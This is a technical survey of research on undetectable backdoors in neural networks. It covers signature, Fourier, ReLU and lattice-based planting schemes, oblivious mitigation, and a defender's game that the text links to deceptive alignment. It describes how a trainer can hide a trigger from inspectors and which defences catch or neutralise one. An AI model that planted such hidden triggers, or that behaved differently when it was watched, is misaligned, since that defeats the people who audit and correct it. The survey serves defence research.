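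The second white-box construction uses ReLU units, which return ⟨g, x⟩ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network approves an application if the average over all units exceeds a threshold, and training determines only this threshold. Snoogle draws the weights with extra variance along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates, so adding a multiple of that direction to an input raises the average. If inputs have length 1 and Snoogle has doubled the variance along the secret direction, an ordinary input gives an average of about 0.4, and adding three units of the secret direction raises it to about 1.7. Adding the same length in some other direction raises it to about 1.3, so knowing the secret direction helps only modestly. The backdoor can turn rejections into approvals but not the reverse.

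Detecting the altered weights requires solving sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a direction with few nonzero coordinates along which data vary unusually. Sparse PCA is hard if the planted clique problem is hard. Eggen and colleagues note that this guarantee is weaker than the usual cryptographic one, because the inspector's advantage tends to zero but need not be negligible. It might shrink as slowly as one over the logarithm of d. A client who received many models from the same trainer could then combine the weak evidence from each, which would not work if the advantage were negligible.

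Collins and colleagues built the Fourier version in Python with standard numerical libraries. In their main test, inputs had 64 numbers, the key changed 10 of them, and the network had 1,200 hidden units. The backdoored network was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. The key flipped 86.9% of decisions, and 99.8% after they tightened one parameter. They ran six statistical comparisons of the weights and outputs and found no significant difference from clean networks.

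These tests confirm that the mechanism works, but not that the backdoor is secure at this size. The hardness proof is asymptotic, and Collins and colleagues chose sizes for convenience, without estimating how much computation the best attack would need. There are only about 2^37 ways to choose 10 coordinates out of 64, so hiding the key among them adds little security by cryptographic standards. Their six tests were generic and fixed in advance, whereas the definition allows any efficient inspector, including one who designs a test for this construction.

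A random fake key flipped 48.9% of decisions, because adding any vector of that length changes the cosines by arbitrary amounts and scrambles the vote. Someone without the key could therefore flip most decisions after a few tries. The 2022 definition of undetectability does not require the key to give its holder an advantage over outsiders. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report that outsiders can efficiently outdo the key holder in this construction.

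### What follows for certifying robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Many researchers try to train models that have no adversarial examples within some distance of any input, and to certify that a given model is robust in this sense. Undetectable backdoors are an obstacle to certification.

Suppose a training algorithm always returns robust classifiers, and an efficient certifier approves these but never approves a classifier with adversarial examples. Suppose also that Snoogle plants a backdoor that is undetectable with respect to this algorithm. Activate then produces an adversarial example for every input to the backdoored classifier, so the certifier must reject that classifier. The certifier therefore distinguishes the backdoored classifier from an honest one, which contradicts undetectability. The argument does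 not depend on how the training algorithm achieves robustness, so Goldwasser and colleagues apply it to every robust training algorithm that anyone might develop.

Which certifiers this rules out depends again on their access. The signature backdoor works with any training algorithm, so no certifier that only queries a classifier can be reliable. A certifier that reads the weights could reject any network that contains a signature check. The white-box backdoors would fool that certifier too, but they exist only for particular networks, and the argument requires those networks to be robust when the trainer is honest. Goldwasser and colleagues cite some evidence that random features help robustness, but concede that such networks still have natural adversarial examples. The fake keys that flipped half of all decisions suggest that Fourier networks are far from robust at the distance the backdoor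 uses. The two white-box theorems therefore do not yet show that a robust network can have a double that is vulnerable everywhere but indistinguishable from it under full inspection.

### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

If the bank can't detect a backdoor, it might still prevent or disable one. Goldwasser and colleagues examine three ways of doing this.

The bank could require a cryptographic proof that Snoogle ran the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data. Such a proof would not stop the white-box backdoors, because Snoogle can plant them by following the algorithm and changing only the random numbers. So the bank would also have to supply the random numbers itself, make Snoogle prove that it drew them properly, or have several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training alone, though better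 technology might reduce that work. Even then, the proof would not help a bank that is paying for expertise as well as computing power, because if Snoogle chooses the training method, there is no agreed algorithm for it to prove it ran.

The bank could also train the finished model a little further, hoping that gradient descent would damage the backdoor. This fails against most natural versions of the signature backdoor. On every input that the bank can find, the signature check returns "invalid", and small changes to the check's weights do not affect the output. The gradient for those weights is therefore zero, so training does not change them.

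Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to a whole network by making three copies of it and taking a majority vote. Changing any single weight can affect only one copy, which the other two outvote. A gradient measures the effect of changing one weight at a time, so it is zero for every weight, and further training by gradient descent does nothing, whatever the new goal. The construction is easy to notice, since a bank would see that its training had no effect, and anyone who read the weights would find three copies. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the white-box backdoors can be made to survive further training, and Collins and colleagues did not test it.

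The third countermeasure adds noise when the model is used. The bank evaluates the model at many copies of the input x, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added, and averages the results. Here the model's output can be any number from −1 to 1. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that moving an input by a distance r changes this average by at most about 3.84r/σ, no matter how Snoogle built the model. Averaging can reduce accuracy, but if the true answer changes by at most L per unit of distance and the inputs are spread evenly over some region, the average error grows by at most 2Lσ√d. The bank can measure the smoothed model's accuracy directly, so it need not rely on those two assumptions.

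How much protection this gives depends on the size of the input. Goldwasser and colleagues work through a case in which L is d^(−3/4). If the input has a million numbers, a σ of 3.2 adds at most 0.2 to the average error. The Fourier key from the earlier example has length 20, and the theorem allows a change of that length to move the output by up to 24. Since the output only ranges from −1 to 1, the theorem guarantees nothing here. If σ grows with d^(1/4), as in their example, the guarantee eventually becomes strong enough to limit the key's effect, because the key's length grows only with d^(1/6). At these settings, that takes an input of about 10^19 numbers.

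A larger σ protects against larger changes but blurs the model more. If Snoogle knows which σ the bank will use, it can prepare a backdoor that relies on larger changes. For instance, noise would normally ruin a signature, but an error-correcting code can protect it against a limited amount of noise. In the worst case, the noise needed to disable the backdoor would also make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

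### How far the impossibility claim reaches

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that "under standard cryptographic assumptions, detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Their theorems cover the following cases:

| Construction | Networks covered | Hidden from | Assumed to be hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Any classifier with room for a signature in its inputs | Clients who can only query | Inverting one-way functions |
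| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer with random, untrained weights | Clients who read every weight | Lattice problems |
| Random ReLU features | One hidden layer with random, untrained weights and one trained threshold | Clients who read every weight, up to a small advantage | Planted clique |

None of these cases is a deep network whose weights all come from training and are open to inspection, such as an image classifier that a company downloads from a public repository. Size is only one obstacle to extending the results to such networks. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, point out that random weights have a known distribution, so an honest network has a precise description that a backdoored one can be made to match. Nobody can write down the distribution of the weights in a pre-trained model, so it is unclear what a backdoored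 version would have to be indistinguishable from, let alone how to prove that it is. The reduction for Fourier networks also requires training to leave the hidden weights unchanged, whereas ordinary training adjusts them thousands of times.

The theorems show that, under their assumptions, no efficient method can reliably recognise backdoors in every classifier, even with access to all the weights. Some backdoors may still be detectable, because a particular attacker may use a method that leaves traces. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted by tampering with training data would probably be detectable. The game also ends before anyone uses the key, so it leaves open whether the bank could catch a backdoor when someone triggers it. Researchers later defined a separate game for that question.

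*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a theorem that favours the defender against one common kind of attack. In this attack, the attacker can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples, marking some inputs as triggers and the rest as ordinary. Training on these examples produces a model that can tell triggers from other inputs, so the training run is a method for learning the attacker's secret rule. A defender who has as many labelled examples can run the same training and obtain a working copy of the rule. If the rule is too hard for any efficient defender to learn, the attacker's model can't learn it either.

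Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, and both stayed at chance when learning the rule was as hard as a problem related to learning with errors. The theorem does not cover the 2022 backdoors because they are inserted through the training randomness or directly into the weights. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers, which an unsuspecting bank would not have, and it concerns reconstructing a trigger rule rather than detecting that a model has one.

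## What later work changed in the definition of an undetectable backdoor

A backdoor can meet the 2022 definition and still be useless to the trainer who planted it, since outsiders may do at least as well without the key, as they can in the random Fourier feature network. In 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues, who credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing this, added the requirement that the key let its holder do something outsiders can't. Non-replicability doesn't guarantee this advantage, because it compares outsiders who have seen activated inputs with outsiders who haven't. If everyone can flip decisions unaided, both groups do equally well and the condition holds.

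### Backdoor strength

Bogdanov and colleagues measure the value of a key as a ratio of two distances. In their setting, the key holder wants a collision, meaning two different inputs that the network maps to almost the same output. Let δ0 be the largest distance between the outputs for any input x and the partner x′ that the key holder computes from it. Let δ1 be a distance that no efficient outsider can get below, except with negligible probability, even with the full network and a free choice of both inputs. The strength of the backdoor is δ1/δ0. If outsiders can't bring two outputs closer than 0.1 and the key holder can always bring them within 0.001, the strength is 100. Bogdanov and colleagues count a backdoor as meaningful only if its strength is above 1.

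By their account, the Fourier backdoor has strength below 1 when the comparison uses adversarial examples of the kind it produces instead of collisions. The construction therefore satisfies the old definition but fails the new one, so the attack improved the definition itself. Undetectability remains a separate condition.

The new backdoors also let their owner find collisions, which are very different inputs that produce nearly the same output. Collisions are invariance-based, whereas the adversarial examples of 2022 were sensitivity-based, meaning that a small change in the input caused a large change in the output. A forger might use a collision to make a system that compares photographs accept an altered picture as the original. Snoogle could not use collisions to run its profile-cleaning service, because a rejected application would get the same result as the application it collides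 with.

### Choosing the key before the network

The theorem covers deep networks that satisfy three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input, a list of n numbers, by a matrix of random Gaussian numbers with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n. Training leaves this matrix frozen.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz. For some fixed α and β, the distance between two outputs is always between α and β times the distance between the two lists that enter these layers. The ratio β/α is the distortion.
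- The inputs are whole numbers in a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

To plant a backdoor in such a network, the trainer proceeds as follows:

1. Draw the key z, a list of n random signs, each +1 or −1.
2. Draw each row of the matrix from the usual Gaussian distribution, but on the condition that its inner product with z is almost zero.
3. Train the remaining layers as usual.

Adding z to an input then barely changes the first layer's output, and the later layers can magnify the difference by a factor of at most β.

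An outsider has to find a collision from the matrix alone. The later layers can shrink distances only by a limited factor, so two inputs that collide in the output must nearly collide in the first layer too. The difference between these inputs is a list of whole numbers whose weighted sum is close to zero for every row of the matrix. For the single row (1.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.9), the list (1, −1, 1, −1) gives exactly zero. With a thousand rows, the same list has to bring every sum close to zero, and an efficient method for finding such a list would also solve lattice problems in the worst case. Without the third constraint, inputs could be any real numbers, and the outsider could find a perfect collision by solving a system of linear equations, because the matrix has more columns than rows.

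Suppose that n is 1,000,000 and m is 1,000. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem gives a strength of 2^(n/m)/√(nm), which is about 2^985, divided by the distortion. A common activation function, leaky ReLU, multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 and leaves positive ones unchanged, so each layer can multiply the distortion by 100. Ten layers could therefore reduce the strength by a factor of about 2^66, which is small compared with 2^985. Precision matters more, because cancellation this exact requires roughly a thousand binary digits per weight, and networks usually store 32 or fewer. A real backdoor would therefore be far weaker than 2^985.

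### Statistical and computational undetectability

The 2022 white-box backdoors are only computationally undetectable, so an inspector with unlimited time could find them. Bogdanov and colleagues prove statistical undetectability, which puts no limit on the inspector's computing power. They bound the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks. This distance is the largest difference that any test, however slow, can achieve between how often it flags backdoored networks and how often it flags honest ones.

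Unlimited computing time doesn't help detect the backdoor because honest matrices almost always have keys as well. There are 2^n sign lists, and for a random matrix some of them nearly cancel in every row, although nobody can find them efficiently. Planting a key multiplies each matrix's probability by a factor proportional to the number of such lists it has. That number varies little from one matrix to the next, so the distribution hardly changes. The proof of undetectability relies on no unproved assumption. If someone found a fast algorithm for lattice problems, the backdoor would stay hidden but might become useless, since outsiders could find collisions too.

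The distance is about √(m/n), again ignoring logarithmic factors. In the example above it is about 0.03, so an inspector guessing whether a network was backdoored would be right at most about 51.6% of the time. This distance is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, because it shrinks only as a power of m/n.

Adding up the squares of all the numbers in the matrix is an efficient test that gets close to this limit. For an honest matrix, the sum averages a billion, with a standard deviation of about 45,000. For a backdoored one, it averages about 1,000 less, because each of the 1,000 rows has lost its component along the key. This difference is almost impossible to detect in a single network, but if a client received 8,000 backdoored networks, each with its own key, their average would be about two standard errors below the honest value. Statistical undetectability is therefore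 stronger than the 2022 guarantee for Fourier networks in that it covers inspectors with unlimited computing power, but weaker in that it allows efficient inspectors a small advantage, where the 2022 guarantee allows only a negligible one.

### Tests on small networks

Bogdanov and colleagues tested their construction on Fashion-MNIST, 70,000 small grey images of clothing. The frozen first layer compressed each image from 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and the rest of the network turned these into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to be similar for similar images. They chose embeddings because a classifier must reduce its input to ten categories, and a layer that compresses can't be bi-Lipschitz. A bank's loan classifier would violate the second constraint for the same reason.

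A linear classifier using the embeddings classified about 89% of test images correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. In the published example, adding a scaled-up key to a picture of an ankle boot moved its embedding much less than swapping in a different ankle boot. To keep the altered pixels within range, the researchers had to make the images greyer, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5%.

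The theorem guarantees nothing useful at this size. With 784 inputs and 256 rows, √(m/n) is 0.57 and 2^(n/m) is about 8. A trainer can still plant a much more exact key, but honestly generated matrices would have no comparable key, and an inspector with unlimited time could find the planted one. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient inspectors could not find it.

Their search experiments give some support to the claim about strength. For a matrix with 30 rows and 100 columns, the planted key gave a vector of length 3.3 × 10^−10, while the shortest vector found by three search methods had length 0.13, about 400 million times longer. A fourth method, the lattice algorithm LLL, recovers the key if the trainer makes the cancellation too exact. The experiments tested known algorithms on a single layer, so they don't show how much work a purpose-built attack would need.

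### Deeper networks through obfuscation

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) had already extended white-box backdoors beyond one hidden layer with a different method. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation to turn a black-box guarantee, like the signature backdoor's, into a white-box guarantee for a class of neural networks and for language models.

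Backdoors built from obfuscated programs have a weakness in Train, the honest training procedure. A backdoor is undetectable only relative to Train, and an obfuscated program looks very different from an ordinary trained network. Train must therefore obfuscate too, so even the clean models contain obfuscated circuits written out as neural networks. Bogdanov and colleagues call these honest models contrived and the constructions far from practical. A bank could avoid the problem by refusing any network that contains an obfuscated circuit. Random compressing layers are a more natural baseline because engineers already use them to shrink data. In 2026, Choudhary and colleagues and Eggen and colleagues turned to pre-trained image models and gave computational or experimental evidence of undetectability instead of statistical proofs.

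### A key as proof of training

A trainer could also plant a key to prove that a network is theirs. They publish the key z, and anyone can check that the network gives nearly the same output on z as on an input of all zeros. Nobody else can efficiently produce such an input, even with all the weights. The proof works only once, because anyone who has seen z can repeat it. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the trainer show that they know a valid z without revealing it.

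Such a proof would probably survive if a thief retrained the later layers, since the key depends only on the first. But random noise added to the first layer spoils the cancellation, and noise of a few per cent of the weights' usual size would leave the key little better than the best known search without it. A thief could erase the trainer's mark this way, though the model would lose some accuracy. A bank could use the same method against a hostile trainer's backdoor without knowing whether the model had one.

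### Oblivious defence

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) turn removing backdoors without detecting them into a general goal. They compare it to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their definition concerns a mitigator, an algorithm that can query the suspect model and draw correctly labelled examples. For each true distribution of examples, there must be an ideal distribution of clean models that does not depend on the suspect model. The mitigator is secure if, whenever the suspect model's average error is low enough, the mitigator's output is accurate and is distributed almost exactly like a draw from the ideal distribution. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), notes from an MIT lecture, states this using a simulator, an algorithm that must be able to produce nearly the same answers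 without seeing the suspect model. The trainer's choices then have almost no influence on what the bank uses. Differential privacy uses a similar argument, with one person's record in place of the trainer's model.

A bank could always meet this definition by discarding the model and training its own, so a useful mitigator must also use far fewer resources than retraining would. The bank can check the suspect model's average error on a modest number of examples, but it has to assume that the true labels have a certain mathematical structure, which the attacker can't control.

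A calculator that adds numbers modulo 100 shows how structure helps. Suppose someone has tampered with its answer to 37 + 45. The user picks a random number, say 81, and asks for 37 + 81, which gives 18, and 45 − 81, which gives 64. The user then asks for 18 + 64, which gives 82. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer gives the right sum. But if the attacker has corrupted every sum that begins with 37, only 1% of all sums, this method fails because one of the queries always begins with 37. For the defence to be reliable, each query, taken by itself, must look like an ordinary random input.

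Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this when the true labels are close to a linear function and the inputs are uniformly distributed over a bounded convex region. Given an input x*, their local mitigator draws two random points that lie on a line with x*, each uniformly distributed on its own. It queries the model at both points and extends the line through the two values back to x*. If the points lie 8 and 10 units away on the same side of x* and the model returns 21 and 25, the answer at x* is 5. The mitigator repeats this and takes the median. It needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to n.

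However, extrapolation magnifies errors. If the second value were 25.2 instead of 25, the answer would be 4.2, so an error of 0.2 would become an error of 0.8. In high dimensions, random points tend to lie close together and far from x*, and the error grows in proportion to n. To guarantee an answer within δ, the theorem requires a model that is accurate to δ/(20n) on most inputs. For an input of a million numbers, that is δ divided by 20 million. The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within the tolerance δ. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined version lowers the growth to about n^0.9 and stops the attacker from shifting the average answer.

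For polynomials of degree d, the mitigator uses d + 1 points on the line, and errors can grow by a factor of order (nd²)^d, where n is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs and degree 3, this factor is about 700 million.

The global mitigator returns a whole clean model instead of one answer at a time. It applies when the inputs are uniformly random bit strings and the true labels are a weighted sum of parities, with every nonzero weight at least τ in size. A parity depends only on whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Any model whose error is below a small multiple of τ² must contain the same important parities as the true labels, whatever its backdoor. The mitigator uses the suspect model only to find these parities, by querying it with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, and then estimates their weights from clean examples. The output's total variation distance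 from the ideal distribution is negligible.

This covers small decision trees and functions that depend on few of their inputs. For functions of degree log n, the mitigator runs in polynomial time, while the standard method of learning from scratch takes about n^(log n) steps. But the suspect model's error must be of order 1/n², which is about one in a million for 1,000 input bits.

The 2022 defence, averaging over noisy copies of an input, requires no such structure, but Alam and Saalmann point out how a trainer can defeat it. For example, a trainer who wants a tax authority's model to flag one particular person can corrupt its answers on every filing close to that person's, so that its answers on the noisy copies are all wrong too. Oblivious defence spreads its queries over the whole range of inputs, where a trainer can't corrupt many answers without failing the accuracy test.

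Real loan applications and photographs are not uniformly distributed, and companies rarely outsource the training of a linear function. The lecture notes leave open whether natural language has any useful structure of this kind. For language models, oblivious defence is so far only a definition of what a remedy must achieve.

### Mitigation against detection

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare detection and mitigation as defences against adversarial inputs when the model's trainer is honest. The trainer publishes a model, an attacker sends an input, and a defender responds. Under detection, the defender must flag any input that the model gets wrong. Under mitigation, the defender may instead supply a correct answer. Neither defence may flag many ordinary inputs.

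For classification, detection and mitigation are equivalent. A defender with a detector can use the model's own answer whenever the detector raises no flag. A defender with a mitigator can flag every input on which the mitigator and the model disagree, since only one label is right. The second argument fails for generated text, because two good models often give different valid answers to the same question.

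Gluch and Goldwasser prove, under strong cryptographic assumptions, that for some generative tasks mitigation is possible but detection is not. In their task, each question has a level of difficulty, and a valid answer to a question at level k is also a question about √k levels higher. Encryption hides the level of some questions from the defender. The attacker feeds the model's answers back to it as questions until the model fails on one, then submits that question. The defender can't tell that the question is unusually hard, but can answer it with the help of some fresh examples. If training used a million examples, about a thousand more are enough, up to a constant factor. The task is artificial, so the theorem doesn't show that the same is true of ordinary writing.

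They leave open whether the equivalence for classification holds when the trainer is malicious. Where oblivious defence works, though, a bank can compare the cleaned answer with the suspect model's answer. A large disagreement may be an ordinary error, but it may also reveal a trigger as someone uses it, even if the bank could never have found that trigger by inspecting the model.

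## A game for catching a backdoor when it is triggered

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) defined a security game in which a defender tries to detect when a backdoor is triggered, and worked out when the defender can win. They use backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training because it recognises that it is being trained. They note that their game makes the triggers random, but nothing would make such a model's triggers random.

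### The four steps

Each function in the game outputs 0 or 1, for example "reject" or "approve", and belongs to an agreed class, such as all networks with a certain architecture.

1. The attacker chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an original function f.
2. The challenger draws the trigger x* at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees x* and picks a backdoored function f*. It must give the opposite answer to f on x*, and may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
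4. The challenger flips a coin and hands the defender either f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*. The defender has to tell which.

The defender has the full description of the function and can draw more random inputs, but can label them only with the suspect function. The attacker knows the defender's method. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

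Goldwasser and colleagues made nearly the reverse choices in their work on oblivious defence, where nature sets the distribution and the attacker picks the input. Their defender needs only a good output that the attacker can't influence, whereas the defender here must work out what f itself would have output.

The order of the first three steps matters because f and f* are otherwise interchangeable. One example is the class of functions that return 1 on a single n-bit input and 0 on all the others, with every input equally likely. If the attacker could see x* before choosing f, they could remove an existing backdoor instead of inserting one, by choosing the f that returns 1 on x* and an f* that returns 1 on some other random input. These functions differ on only two of the 2^n inputs, one of which is x*. However the coin lands, the defender would receive a function that returns 1 on one random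 input, together with an unrelated random input, and could only guess.

In the real game, f is already fixed when the challenger draws x*, so f almost certainly returns 0 at x* and f* must return 1. The defender can reject whenever the output is 1. With 20-bit inputs, this strategy fails about once in a million games.

### PAC learning and VC dimension

The general defence comes from learning theory. In 1984 Leslie Valiant defined probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learning algorithm receives random inputs labelled by an unknown function from a given class. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a rule that disagrees with that function on at most a chosen fraction ε of inputs. This must hold for every function in the class and every distribution of inputs. The class is efficiently PAC learnable if the algorithm's running time is polynomial in the input length, 1/ε and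 1/δ.

The number of examples needed depends mainly on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Consider classifiers that approve everyone whose income is above some cutoff. Any single applicant can be approved or rejected, depending on the cutoff, but no cutoff approves someone who earns 30,000 and rejects someone who earns 50,000, so the VC dimension is 1. It rises to 2 if a classifier can have both a lower and an upper cutoff. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the VC dimension of a neural network is close to its number of parameters. Under the standard bounds, which Kaneko gives, learning a class of VC dimension d with permitted error ε takes about d/ε examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

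### Relearning and voting

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can win with probability approaching 1 if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d. The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect function and uses them to predict the answer on the suspect input. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and rejects if most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's answer.

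This works because f* differs from f so rarely that a modest sample usually contains no input on which they differ. The labels then all match f's, and learning from them recovers f's answer. A larger sample gives better predictions but is more likely to include an altered label. Christiano and colleagues use samples of about 1/(5ε) inputs, which keeps the chance of an altered label to at most 1/5.

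Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. Each sample then has about 200,000 inputs. If the labels are clean, a 1994 prediction method by David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth is wrong on a random input with probability at most 1,000/200,000, or 0.5%. With 2,000 rounds of voting, the chance that samples with altered labels spoil the result is below one in 20,000. Voting helps less with inputs that the method tends to get wrong in every round, so the final bounds are weaker than 0.5%. The defender rejects at most 1% of ordinary inputs and misses a trigger at most 2% of the time, so its chance of losing is at most the average of the two, 1.5%. In general, this chance is less than 15dε.

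The 2,000 rounds use 400 million inputs in total. Training one model on all of them would be riskier, because about 400 could be copies of x* with the altered label. A bank that received a million applications might have to refer up to 10,000 of them to its staff because of false alarms, which is a nuisance but probably manageable.

One step of the proof relies on the trigger being random. The challenger drew x* without regard to f, so f's answer on x* is no harder to predict than its answer on any other input. An attacker who could choose the trigger would look for an input on which relearning gets f's answer wrong.

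If ε is as large as 1/d, no method works. The attacker takes 1,000 inputs that the class can label in every way, makes them equally likely, chooses f's label for each by a coin toss, and reverses the label of x* to get f*. The labels are just as random after the reversal, so the defender can only guess. When ε is one in a million, a diluted version of this attack still beats every defender about 0.05% of the time. The best possible failure rate in the example therefore lies between 0.05% and 1.5%.

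For a network with a billion parameters, 15dε falls below one half, the failure rate of guessing, only when ε is less than about one in 30 billion. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that VC bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks. Real training often needs far fewer examples than the bounds suggest, and a defence built on training would benefit from this too.

Christiano and colleagues also give a defence that doesn't relearn the function from labelled samples. The defender draws one function h at random from the class, with a probability that falls off as e^(−mD), where D is the share of inputs on which h and the suspect function disagree and m is a number the defender sets. The defender rejects if the two functions disagree on the suspect input. Replacing f by f* changes the probability of drawing any particular h by a factor of at most e^(2mε). Differential privacy similarly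 bounds the influence of one person's record by a ratio. The guarantee is weaker than that of voting by a logarithmic factor, but the defender needs only one draw and might approximate it by adding Gaussian noise to the network's weights.

### Defenders with limited time

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also define efficient defendability. The defender must run in time polynomial in n and 1/δ, and in return the attacker must keep ε below one over some polynomial in n and 1/δ.

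Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the efficient learning algorithm in place of the 1994 method. The converse fails in the random oracle model, where every program can query one shared function whose values are independent coin tosses. One counterexample is the class of functions that each have an n-bit key and output the oracle's value on the key followed by the input. These functions can't be learned efficiently, since their values on a few inputs give no information about the others. But any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* close enough to f, and the defender wins by always accepting.

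The defender wins that example only because the attacker has no legal move, so Christiano and colleagues extend it to ensure that the attacker always has one. Each function may now override its answer on one input, which its description must specify. The defender checks whether the suspect input is the specified one. This class is still contrived, but they conjecture that a similar class exists without the oracle if one-way functions exist. Pseudorandom functions are the obvious replacement, but two different keys might give nearly identical functions, which would give the attacker another legal move.

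### Circuits that nobody can defend efficiently

A Boolean circuit computes its answer by passing bits through AND, OR and NOT gates. Christiano and colleagues prove that the class of polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

The attack uses a pseudorandom function that is puncturable, which means the holder of its key K can make a punctured key that gives the same output as K on every input except x*. To someone who has only the punctured key, the true output on x* looks like a random bit. The attacker builds f as an obfuscated circuit that uses K to compute the function, with one bit of output per input. After seeing x*, the attacker builds f* as an obfuscated circuit that contains the punctured key and a stored output for x*, which is the opposite of the true bit. The two circuits differ on only one of the 2^n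 inputs.

To show that the defender can't tell the two cases apart, the proof moves from one to the other in three steps:

- **From f with a random input to f with x\*.** Nothing changes, because x* is itself a random input that has no connection with f.
- **From f to an intermediate circuit.** This circuit contains the punctured key and the true bit for x*. It behaves exactly like f, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable once the attacker has padded them to the same size.
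- **From the intermediate circuit to f\*.** Only the stored bit changes, from the true one to its opposite. A defender who noticed the change could tell the true bit from a coin toss using the punctured key alone, which the pseudorandom function rules out.

A polynomial-time defender therefore wins with probability at most negligibly above 1/2, but only because its computation is limited. A defender with unlimited time would almost never lose the same game. For example, if the inputs have 128 bits and each circuit can be described in a million bits, the VC dimension d is at most a million, and 15dε is at most about 4 × 10^−32.

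The attack depends on a rule that lets the attacker choose the original function too. As with the obfuscated backdoors of 2024, even the clean function is obfuscated, so a bank could refuse it. Kaneko also observes that the attack requires choosing the function directly, which an attacker who can only poison training data cannot do. The theorem rules out a single efficient defence for all polynomial-size circuits, but smaller classes of circuits may still have one.

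A defender who knew K could compute the true bit for x* and compare it with the suspect circuit's output. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose studying games in which the defender gets some information about how the attacker built the function.

### Mechanistic defences

A decision tree reads one input bit at a time, and each bit's value determines which bit it reads next, until it reaches a leaf labelled 0 or 1, which is its output. For trees with polynomially many leaves and uniformly random inputs, Christiano and colleagues found a defence that needs no samples and takes no more time than evaluating the tree once. The defender follows the suspect input to its leaf and rejects the input if the tree read too many bits on the way.

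Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender rejects any input that leads to 17 or more questions. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth 17 or more with probability at most 1/131,072. There are at most 1,000 such leaves, so the defender rejects fewer than 0.8% of ordinary inputs.

The trigger is a random input too, so it almost always reaches a leaf of the original tree after at most 16 questions. If it also did so in the backdoored tree, fixing at most 32 bits would be enough to send an input to both of those leaves. At least one input in 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, would follow both paths, and the two trees would disagree on every one of them. If ε is one in ten billion, that is more disagreement than the attacker is allowed, so the trigger must go through at least 17 questions in the backdoored tree. The argument needs independent, evenly distributed bits, because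 otherwise a long path could be common.

Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it exploits how the function computes its answer. Relearning uses only the function's answers on many inputs, whereas the depth check runs the tree on the suspect input alone and examines the path it takes. The depth check is also faster than any possible learning algorithm for these trees. Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient way to learn such trees from random examples, but efficient methods exist for learners that can also evaluate the tree on inputs they choose, as a defender who holds the tree can.

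An analogous check for Boolean formulas would look at the bits entering each gate and reject if some gate received a combination that random inputs rarely produce. (A formula is a circuit that uses each intermediate result only once.) Thomas Read found a backdoor that defeats this check. The original formula f is simply xₙ AND xₙ₋₁. The backdoored formula f* starts with v = x₁ and then, for each i from 2 to n − 1, replaces v by

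(v OR (xₙ AND xᵢ)) AND xᵢ.

The last v is its answer. If xₙ is 1, each step sets v to xᵢ regardless of its previous value, so the answer is xₙ₋₁, the same as f's. If xₙ is 0, each step sets v to v AND xᵢ, so the answer is 1 only if all the other bits are 1, whereas f's answer is always 0. The formulas therefore disagree on a single input, 11…10.

On that trigger, every OR gate receives a 1 from v and a 0 from the bracket. This combination also occurs on one in eight random inputs, when xₙ and the previous bit are 1 and xᵢ is 0. Every combination at every other gate is at least as common, so the check detects nothing unusual. The backdoor would be obvious if someone rewrote f* as (x₁ AND x₂ AND … AND xₙ₋₁) OR (xₙ AND xₙ₋₁), because the first bracket equals 1 with probability only 2^−(n−1). A defence might therefore rewrite formulas before checking them, but Christiano and colleagues give no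 general method for finding a form that reveals a backdoor.

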